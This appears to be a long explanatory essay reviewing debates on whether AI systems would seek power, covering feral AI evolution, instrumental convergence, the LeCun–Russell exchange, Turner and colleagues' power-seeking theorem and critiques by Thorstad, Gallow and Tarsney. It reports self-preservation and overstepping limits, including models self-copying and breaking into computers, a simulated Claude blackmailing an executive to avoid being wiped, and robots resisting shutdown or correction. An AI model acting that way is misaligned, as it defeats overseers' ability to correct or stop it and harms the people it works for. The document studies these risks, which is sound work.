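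Developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in 100,000 tasks. Developers who test it on 10,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will happen about 10 times a day. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders judged by behaviour too. But a dog that very rarely bites a stranger does limited damage, so the comparison doesn't help him much here.

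Müller and colleagues also argue that the means of escape already exist. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They admit that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but they think such abilities could start evolution.

They add that deception, whether it evolves or comes from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to copy themselves with variations. Boudry thinks models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings mimic something dangerous carries genes that spread because the mimicry works, whereas a released model's future, he argues, doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is doubtful even on his own account of breeding, because if developers retrain the models they catch deceiving people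 and build on the ones that seem honest, a model's success in fooling people affects which models come next.

Last, Müller and colleagues defend a comparison with COVID-19 from their original paper, which asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that their point was that people already knew the routes by which such diseases reach humans, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and he expects dangerous feral AI systems to be just as hard to foresee, but if he is right, that is a reason for more caution.

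He also objects that people who appeal to precaution ignore what is lost by doing without a technology. He blames opposition to Golden Rice for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. Still, he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it appears from the exchange.

### Signs that breeding has turned into evolution

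Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh suggest a way to make the dispute easier to settle. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to check five properties of an AI system and the software around it:

- **Copying:** it can start new copies of itself without a person's approval.
- **Inheritance:** the copies keep changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code.
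- **Variation:** it can produce such changes, for instance by rewriting or retraining itself.
- **Selection:** something, such as rewards, sales or escaping deletion, makes some versions more common than others.
- **Access:** it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like.

A system could have several of these features and still be under human control. Most computer viruses copy themselves but don't vary, while the Darwin Gödel Machine varies but doesn't control which of its versions survive. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, an inspector should pay most attention to who approves new copies and who decides which versions continue, because a system has gone feral if nobody does either.

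Suppose an agent sells advertising and has to pay for its own computing. Whenever it has money to spare, it rents another server and starts a copy of itself with slightly different instructions. Copies that run out of money shut down. The owner set this up to make a profit and never asked for an agent that resists being switched off. But if one copy happens to hide some of its servers from him, it and its descendants will survive when he tries to close the business.

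Boudry thinks an AI would need thousands of generations of blind selection to develop a desire for dominance or self-preservation, unless someone programmed it in. But an AI that copied itself once an hour would go through 8,760 generations in a year, about as many as people have had in 220,000 years. AIs can also pass on what they learn to their descendants, which animals mostly can't do through their genes.

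Rana and Singh therefore want developers to record each agent's ancestry, make every variant revocable, and forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. One of Boudry's readers argued that the Hugging Face breach had already erased the line between domesticated and feral AI. The agents did get outside their limits, but evolution needs lasting lineages, and the reader describes a swarm of short-lived sandboxes.

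Some feral systems might plan their own improvements instead of evolving blindly. Boudry and Friederich think intelligent agents would probably do this. In that case, we couldn't use natural selection to predict what they would become, or count on human breeders' preferences to shape them.

Even blind selection doesn't always produce a dominance drive. It favours whatever helps a lineage persist, and bacteria have persisted for billions of years without caring about rank. Zador and LeCun's elephant example suggests that the drive evolves where rank brings rewards such as mates. The advertising agent's descendants might become very hard to delete without wanting to give anyone orders.

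### Control without the drive

Zador, LeCun and Pinker make a good case that intelligence alone doesn't bring a drive to dominate, and Boudry and Friederich make a good case that the way companies now develop AI is unlikely to produce one. But both cases are about control that a system wants for its own sake. An agent could also seek control because it would help with some other goal. The mother, for example, ran for the school board because she wanted to keep the bus, without any evolved instinct for sitting on school boards. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave this possibility out of their argument, though Boudry says elsewhere that he finds it speculative.

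## Why might an AI with almost any goal have a reason to seek power?

The best-known argument that machines would seek control as a means to other goals begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented it at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argues that even a chess robot would cause trouble unless its makers designed it very carefully.

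### The chess robot

The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro gives a fuller version of the example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. Roboticists often tell people who worry about robots that we can always unplug them. But an unplugged robot wins no games, so this robot will rate that future very low and try to prevent it. If it expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, and its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

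The same logic gives the robot a reason to back up its data and keep copies of itself in several places. It will resist anyone who wants to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess. More computing power would improve its game, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The robot has no liking for power and no grudge against anyone. Like the mother who ran for the school board to save a bus, it seeks power as a means to something else, but she cares about many other things too and wouldn't harm the other candidates to win.

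Omohundro reports in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the argument to friends, while some adults in his own audiences have stood up and screamed at him. The basic step is simple, but it is harder to explain why a machine would pursue one goal so single-mindedly.

Omohundro argues that advanced systems will come to maximise expected utility, because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and ending up back where she started. A system that can rewrite its own code has a reason to remove such weaknesses before a rival finds them. Tarsney also models agents as maximising expected utility, but is sceptical of this argument for the assumption. An agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit it loses little by being slightly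 inconsistent. And even a perfectly consistent agent could have a utility function with many terms, including one for leaving people alone.

Omohundro doubts that barriers would stop such a system. If its designers locked it out of its own code, it would treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a second program to do the forbidden work. He would rather give AI systems cooperative goals from the start, and constrain them with laws and enforcement of the kind that keeps most human sociopaths from doing harm.

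### Bostrom's list

In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), Nick Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. Nearly everyone has a reason to file a tax return, whatever their goals, without having a drive to do it.

Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He notes exceptions to most of them.

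An agent can usually do more for its goal if it survives. But software can copy itself, so an AI system may not care whether a particular copy keeps running, as long as some agent with the same goal does. Bostrom therefore thinks that preserving its final goals is an even more basic motive for such a system than survival. Still, an agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. One that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others check that it had, so that they would make deals with it. People also knowingly change their goals, as when a couple decides to have a child, expecting to care about the child in a way that they don't yet.

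Better thinking helps with most goals, but not all, and it isn't always worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. Better technology doesn't benefit everyone either. Mechanised looms, for example, harmed the handloom weavers who opposed them.

Bostrom thinks that even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. His example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. If the first count has a 1% chance of being wrong and each further check makes a mistake ten times less likely, three more checks reduce the chance to one in 100,000. Because that chance is still above zero and the agent cares about nothing else, it keeps checking and acquiring equipment to check with. As Bostrom says,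 this holds only if acquiring the resources doesn't sacrifice anything the agent values. An agent that put even a slight value on leaving things undisturbed would stop after a few checks. He also allows that agents may not find it worthwhile to expand if they lack technology that makes expansion easy or have equally powerful rivals.

Omohundro and Bostrom said little explicitly about power, but Tarsney suggests that most or all of the things on lists like theirs are forms of power or ways of getting it. An agent that no longer exists can't bring anything about, and money, information and intelligence all widen the range of outcomes an agent can reach.

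### Could a machine be too clever to want paperclips?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. He uses it to answer the objection that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would also be intelligent enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. The name comes from a graph with perpendicular axes for an agent's intelligence and its goals, on which almost every point represents a possible agent. There may be a few exceptions, since a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

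Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be extremely good at planning, such as booking all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

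Some philosophers think there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. David Hume denied that beliefs alone can motivate anyone, and if he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and remain indifferent. Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might be a superb planner without ever acquiring those beliefs.

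The thesis is about what is possible, not which goals AI systems are likely to have or how hard it would be to give them good ones. Its role in the argument is to show that an intelligent agent won't necessarily be kind or dislike power. Instrumental convergence then suggests what an intelligent agent without those qualities would do.

Zador and LeCun start from almost the same premise when they compare intelligence to horns. Bostrom shares their impatience with people who imagine machines as humans. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazines whose covers showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if an insect would find her attractive. Zador and LeCun conclude that a machine won't have our ambition, and Bostrom adds that it won't automatically have our scruples either. They disagree about whether a machine with neither would leave us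 alone.

He also warns against trusting an agent just because it currently has reasons to cooperate. A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate fully while people supply its electricity. If it comes to expect that it could calculate more digits without them, it will turn on them at once, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In 2019 LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion. Stuart Russell had already told *Vanity Fair* that a robot needs no survival instinct to protect itself, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

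Russell made the point on Facebook with a toy model. A robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however unlikely the person is to interfere. If the chance of interference is 1% and nothing else can go wrong, the robot gets the coffee 99% of the time without pressing the button and every time if it presses it. Russell stressed that hatred, love of power and a survival instinct play no part in this.

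Zador questioned whether killing the human is a robot's best way to avoid being switched off. He argued that people would retaliate, and that a robot too powerful to fear them could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting a force field round its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who solves *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid.

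Russell's result depends on the assumption that pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it carried a 5% risk that somebody would smash the robot, the robot would do better to leave it alone and accept the 1% risk of interference. But it would do so only because of those odds, and would press the button if they shifted enough in its favor.

LeCun gave five answers, three of which concern the robot's objective. His first was that the robot no longer wishes to survive once it has delivered the coffee, so you can then turn it off. This is right about a robot that wants to deliver one cup and is sure it has done so. But it doesn't cover stopping the robot before it finishes, and many useful goals have no such end point. Elliot Olds, who began the argument under LeCun's post, had given the example of an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

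LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without building in safeguards. He compared it to selling cars without brakes. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objective all the time, and gave the example of LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had once set its software to maximise clicks. Richard Mallah added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong financial reasons to release AI before it is safe enough. Francesca Rossi, who was more hopeful than Russell, agreed that giving machines our values is still a research problem.

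This objection doesn't really contradict Omohundro, who said only that the tendencies will appear unless something counteracts them. LeCun expects engineers to counteract them, so the dispute is partly about whether engineers will do so.

His third answer was that only incompetent designers would be unable to add new terms to the objective when something unforeseen goes wrong. He argued that we correct children by teaching them and companies by passing laws, and that machines should be easier to correct because we can change their software directly. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks, and Russell thought it fortunate that the company could still reset the objective.

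The strongest reply to this third answer is Omohundro's point about checkers. If a robot would achieve less of its present goal after a correction, it has a reason to prevent the correction. Facebook's software could neither foresee nor prevent a change to its objective, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a machine that could do both would behave. People need a way of correcting the machine that it can't block or has no reason to block. Yoshua Bengio made the related point that the more powerful an agent is, the more damage a mistake in its objective does and the less time people have to react.

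LeCun also argued that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing power. Bengio thought such guardian machines might make things worse, because they would be armed and could also have the wrong objectives.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones do. His evidence was that solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate each other. But the more an instrumental goal would help a planning agent get what it ultimately wants, the harder the agent will pursue it. The mother who fought hard for her seat would hardly have bothered if it had raised the bus's chances by only one percentage point. An animal that lives alone has little to gain from rank, so Omohundro would also expect orangutans not to seek dominance.

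LeCun said that no existing AI system was autonomous, because all of them were trained in advance and then carried out a task with no regard to the objective. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but it doesn't fit the models that broke into Hugging Face in an attempt to complete a test.

Bengio suspected that the two sides differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. He wrote that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of getting machines' values right, while Russell wouldn't be when humanity's existence was at stake.

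### Turning "almost any goal" into mathematics

Russell's point, which he called a simple mathematical observation, concerned one goal in one tiny world. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove something about most goals in a large class of worlds. They hoped to clarify the dispute between those who expect intelligent machines to seek power and those who think such fears come from imagining machines as people.

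The setting is a Markov decision process, which is like a board game for one player. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, like a position on the board. An *action* is a move that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A *reward function* gives every state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is *optimal* if no other policy earns more total reward. The rules of the game stay fixed while the reward function varies, so we can ask which moves are best for most reward functions.

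To measure an agent's power in a given state, Turner and colleagues take a reward function, work out the most reward that the agent could collect from that state onwards, and then average this over many reward functions. The exact formula for a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. *V*\* is the most total reward the agent can collect, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state it is already in. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

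For example, let each state's reward be a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the best of two states and stay there gets 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from it gets 3/4, and with *n* states it gets *n*/(*n* + 1). More options mean more power, although each new one adds less than the one before.

### Three cases out of four

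In a simple example, switching an agent off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it reach any of three others. All four outcomes are permanent. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, staying on is best in three cases out of four. In those cases, the agent prefers to stay on because it can't reach its favourite outcome once it is off, even if it doesn't value being on for its own sake.

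If staying on leads to *n* outcomes instead of three, the proportion is *n*/(*n* + 1). With one outcome it is 50%, so there is no tendency either way. With nine it is 90%, and with 999 it is 99.9%.

Turner and colleagues rearrange rewards instead of assigning probabilities to them, so their argument doesn't require knowing whether the four outcomes are equally likely to be the favourite. For example, a reward function that gives 10 for off, 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C favours being off. Swapping the rewards for off and A produces one that favours staying on. Every reward function that favours off has a partner of this kind, and no two share a partner, because repeating the swap brings back the original. So at least as many rearrangements of these four numbers favour staying on as favour being off.

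In this small case, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. The largest reward goes to off in six of them and to A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is again best in three quarters of them. The swap alone guarantees only that staying on is best in at least as many assignments as switching off.

In one example, Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the video game Pac-Man but replace its usual score with a reward that could be for anything. If the player moves left, a ghost kills it and the game ends in one fixed state. The player can still reach thousands of states, and remain in them, by moving in another direction, so moving left is a mistake for most reward functions over the long run. This holds even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's ordinary aim.

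### What the theorem covers

The paper has two main kinds of result. The first holds however much the agent cares about the future. If the possibilities opened by one action include a copy of those opened by another, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. The copy must be exact, and few realistic environments contain one.

The second kind covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent won't end up in a given resting state if it could settle in at least two others. It may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room on its way somewhere else. But the agent can't leave shutdown once it has entered it, so to settle elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown entirely.

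These results concern optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. Real AI systems see only part of their surroundings, and they learn policies that are rarely optimal. An optimal policy can use options that no real agent would find. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They sketch a second measure of power that counts only the policies an agent knows about. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

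"Most reward functions" also refers to a count of the ways rewards can be rearranged among outcomes, but developers don't choose goals by rearranging rewards at random. If they managed to build agents half of which preferred to be off whenever someone asked, no more than half would have a reason to resist being turned off, even if staying on led to a million outcomes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, though they suspect that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between LeCun, who is confident in safeguards, and Russell, who doubts them.

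The option with the most power isn't always the best one, either. Suppose a traveller can walk to a large station with trains to three towns, or to a small station with trains to two of them. By the measure above, the large station gives her a power of 3/4 and the small one 2/3. But if the small station gets her to its two towns sooner, she should choose it whenever her favourite is one of those two, which happens two times out of three. Turner and colleagues construct an abstract case with these numbers to show that their result isn't true by definition. Tarsney has since proved related results without assuming that agents collect rewards step by step, while Thorstad and Gallow doubt that the usefulness of power in this sense would lead AI systems to take it from people.

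The theorem doesn't settle that last question, because it models people as part of the environment rather than as other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them, but they admit that they don't yet understand formally when gaining power means taking it from someone else. A robot that stops its owner from switching it off takes that choice away from her, whereas Pac-Man can stay alive without taking anything from the ghosts.

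## Does the usefulness of power show that AI systems will pursue it?

Thorstad finds a wider gap in the argument that machines will seek power than the one Turner and colleagues admit to. He thinks the argument's defenders tend to run together three claims:

1. Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control of its future for good.

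Almost everyone could use more money, and most people work for some of it, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find ruling the world unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves in one sentence, with the word "implying", from the claim that some things are useful for many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects to that step in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Before we can predict that an agent will pursue something useful, we need to know what the attempt would require, how likely it is to work and what else the agent could be doing.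 He thinks people hide this step when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power, because they could mean either that power would be useful to have or that it would be worth pursuing. We can predict what the system will do only from the second meaning.

Some people answer that a superintelligent machine could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are making an assumption about the machine's desires, which the orthogonality thesis gives us reason not to make. Gallow is right about drawbacks such as guilt or boredom. But a burglar who can open any lock spends less time on each door and runs less risk of arrest, whatever he thinks of burglary. A more capable machine could likewise gain power in less time and with less risk.

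### Nine percentage points

Suppose an agent is looking for a treatment for a disease. It has a 0.90 chance of success if people stay in charge. If it seizes control of the laboratories, the electricity supply and the government, so that nobody can interrupt it, the chance rises to 0.99. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, so control is worth an extra 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 to it. Power is therefore useful to the agent, but whether it takes power depends on how much it objects to disempowering people. If it counts disempowering them as a loss of more than 0.09, it will leave them in charge. If it counts it as a loss of 0.05, it will take over, even though it would rather not disempower anyone.

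The required weight of 0.09 on humanity losing control seems low, since an agent that gives it less weight cares less than a tenth as much about that loss as about finishing one project. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use nation-states to make a similar point. A state that seeks power needn't destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

But the threshold rises with the stakes, because the agent refuses to disempower people only if it rates the harm above the gain in probability multiplied by the value of success. If success is worth 100, it has to rate the harm above 9, and if success is worth 10,000, above 900. An agent that always rates the harm at 50 will therefore leave people alone during the smaller project and disempower them during the larger one. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable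 goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He distinguishes it from "catastrophic underweighting", in which the agent gives far too little weight to that harm, like the agent that rated it at 0.05.

Swamping is less likely if the goal has a natural limit. Once everyone with the disease has recovered, an agent trying to cure it has nothing left to gain, whereas an agent that wants as much profit as possible can always gain more. The agent might also refuse to control people no matter what it stood to gain, just as a good doctor won't experiment on an unwilling patient no matter how many others might benefit.

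The risk of failure can also hold an agent back, even one that doesn't care about people. Suppose that if its takeover fails, people will switch it off and it will never find the treatment. If it tries to take over, its chance of finding the treatment is 0.99 times the chance that the takeover works, compared with 0.90 if it cooperates. It should therefore try only if the takeover has more than about a 91% chance of working. But if its chance of finding the treatment under human control were just 0.10, it should try if the takeover had more than about a 10% chance of working. Unlike the doctor's attitude, this restraint gets weaker as the agent becomes better at taking over.

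### What a chatbot's refusal is worth

Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents that care very little about people. An agent that attached slightly too much value to people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't be worth worrying about.

Russell imagined a machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with that goal, it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, and it refused, explaining that its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering. He also asked about a much simpler game-playing agent that had mistakenly collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. GPT-4o rejected that strategy too, because the game gave points for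 chests.

These answers are good evidence against the idea that an advanced machine will follow its instructions literally, with no grasp of what people meant. They are much weaker evidence about what the model would do. A student can explain why cheating is wrong and still cheat. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. If a harmless system and a scheming one would both refuse, a refusal is no evidence that the system is harmless.

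GPT-4o probably wasn't hiding a plan, but the question made its task easy by describing the atrocity in plain words. An agent in the middle of a long project would have to notice for itself that one of its steps was harmful, and then give up some progress to avoid it. Nothing depended on GPT-4o's answer, so we can't infer from it whether the model would set the penalty for disempowering people above or below 0.09.

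In an essay for the website Human Progress, Boudry describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive was going to wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the wipe. Claude would presumably have condemned this blackmail if anyone had asked. Boudry isn't alarmed, because the script pointed so heavily towards blackmail that he thinks Claude was simply continuing the story. He may be right. But the same explanation could apply to Thorstad's model, because he also gave it a part to play, and a wise computer that refuses to harm anybody is as familiar a character as a treacherous one.

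### Sheep and old ladies

Because informal arguments have failed to persuade sceptics, some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad thinks that the theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't establish this, and that it comes at the wrong point in the argument. The theorem helps answer the objection that we could simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over, because it helps explain why the machine might resist. But it doesn't show that the machine would try to take over in the first place. Also, "power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek power to save the whales.

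Thorstad also uses the theorem's own method to reach an implausible conclusion. In the earlier example, being off was one outcome and staying on led to three others. Suppose we replace the "off" outcome with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the other three outcomes remain, the agent's favourite will be in Dreamland in 97 cases out of 100. By this reasoning, most agents should go there and stay, and we could make them safe by telling them about it.

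One objection is that a clever agent would realise that one flock of sheep is much like another, and so would value Dreamland about as much as being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this. If it is true, we can't learn what an agent will prefer by counting outcomes, as the original argument did. A defender of the theorem could reply that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter for real goals, since people build machines to make coffee or money, not to count particular sheep. That seems right, but it relies on information about the machine's goals, which the theorem was meant to do without.

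The theorem also counts rearrangements of an agent's values, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about the actual agent from them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

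How much this should reassure us depends on how reliably developers can instil values. Thorstad thinks training could be far from perfect and still lead a superintelligent machine to conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. If training is not even that reliable, his own good character gives us little reason to expect good character in a machine.

### A machine with random desires

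Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about what a machine will want. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible future a random score for how much she wants it. No future has an advantage at the start, and knowing one score doesn't help us predict the others. He then gives Sia a decision and works out how likely she is to choose each option.

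The futures include what Sia does as well as what she ends up with. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she may prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn people into raw materials. Gallow thinks that if we ruled out such preferences, we would be assuming part of the answer.

In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, no matter what they are. If one option is to seize power, Sia has a 50/50 chance of preferring it, and Tarsney remarks that such a chance in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But Sia would usually have many more than two options, and could then be unlikely to prefer any particular one.

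Gallow finds that Sia's choices are still predictable in three ways. One is that she tends to favour options that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average of many random scores, which will usually be middling, while the value of an option with a definite result depends on a single score and is more often the best (or the worst). In one of his examples with three options, she has a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing them. He doubts that this tendency favours a takeover, since nobody knows how people would respond to one.

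Sia also tends to keep her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes. If she keeps her desires, she will take whichever prize she now prefers, but if she lets someone change them, she will always take the first. That makes three possible futures, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If the values she now places on the three futures all come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is best two times out of three. So Sia might resist people who wanted to shut her down and change what she wants. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Both claims could be true, because Sia might usually keep her desires in cases like this one and still not be irrational when she gives them up.

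Finally, she tends to favour options that lead to more choices later, for much the same reason that staying on was usually best in Turner and colleagues' example.

But a path with more choices ahead can also be more dangerous. Gallow imagines offering Sia a game of Russian roulette. At each round, she can stop and certainly live, or pull the trigger and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If there are at most five rounds, she has six possible plans: she can stop at any one of the five rounds or never stop. Five of the six begin with pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will probably risk her life in the first round. Gallow adds that getting rid of humanity might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents keep presenting us with new decisions.

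Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". The roulette example shows that an agent can prefer having choices without preferring to stay alive. It also shows how strange an agent with random desires would be. No company would knowingly sell an agent that played Russian roulette to get more decisions to make, and an agent that wanted to find a treatment for a disease would have a good reason not to play. So Gallow has a good reply to people who expect a takeover while claiming to know nothing about a machine's goals, but we can learn less from his results about machines whose goals we partly know.

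### An extra name in the hat

Tarsney also starts by assuming that we don't know an agent's goals, but he is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals.

Suppose one door gives an agent a choice between outcomes A and B, and another gives it a choice between C and D. If we measure power by the number of outcomes available, the doors offer equal power, and we can't predict which one the agent will choose without knowing something about its goal. A third door that offers all four outcomes is at least as good as either of the others for every agent. Compared with the A-or-B door, it is better for the half of agents whose favourite is C or D, and the rest won't mind which they take. If those who don't mind toss a coin, about 75% of all agents will choose the door with all four.

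In other cases, we can't even say that two kinds of power are equal. Suppose a club picks its chairman by drawing one of four names from a hat, and you can either remove one name or add two extra slips for one candidate. If you remove a name, each remaining candidate has a one-in-three chance. If you add the slips, your candidate has three of the six slips and so a one-in-two chance, while each of the others has a one-in-six chance.

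Someone who dreads one candidate and likes the other three equally should remove that candidate's name, because that guarantees a good result, while adding slips would leave a one-in-six chance of the bad one. But someone who likes only one candidate should add slips, because that gives her a one-in-two chance of a good result, compared with one in three if she removes a name. Tarsney uses a general version of this case to prove that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing about their goals. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the few outcomes it hates, while one that is hard to please mainly wants a better chance of the few it likes.

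Gallow worries that if "power" means being able to pursue your goals without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, and so are free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his simplest results are elementary but points out that they also cover risk. If a situation would expand an agent's options in every respect, as a large sum of money might, almost any agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The results are less useful in everyday cases, where gaining some options usually means losing others.

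Tarsney's results are most informative when an agent could get absolute power, meaning that it could make any outcome certain. An agent loses nothing by having this power, since it could bring about whatever any other situation offers. Real agents won't get absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming close is nearly as attractive. So if an AI system has a good chance of near-absolute power, we can predict that it will be tempted, even if we know little about its goal, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to risk or give up a great deal. In a world more like ours, even the strongest can't hope for so much, and people who seek power take great risks and give up a quiet private life. In that world, we may be able to predict little about what AI systems will do from the usefulness of power.

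An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also admits that an agent might dislike seeking power. But if we know nothing about its preferences, he thinks, we should consider it just as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake, so the two possibilities may cancel out. Developers, however, could try to make the dislike more likely.

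### When taking over is easy

Carlsmith's claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is more modest than his critics' examples might suggest. He argued that highly capable agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he added the qualifier "other things equal". He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. His argument requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power in a dangerous way, so it could still hold if most agents left us alone.

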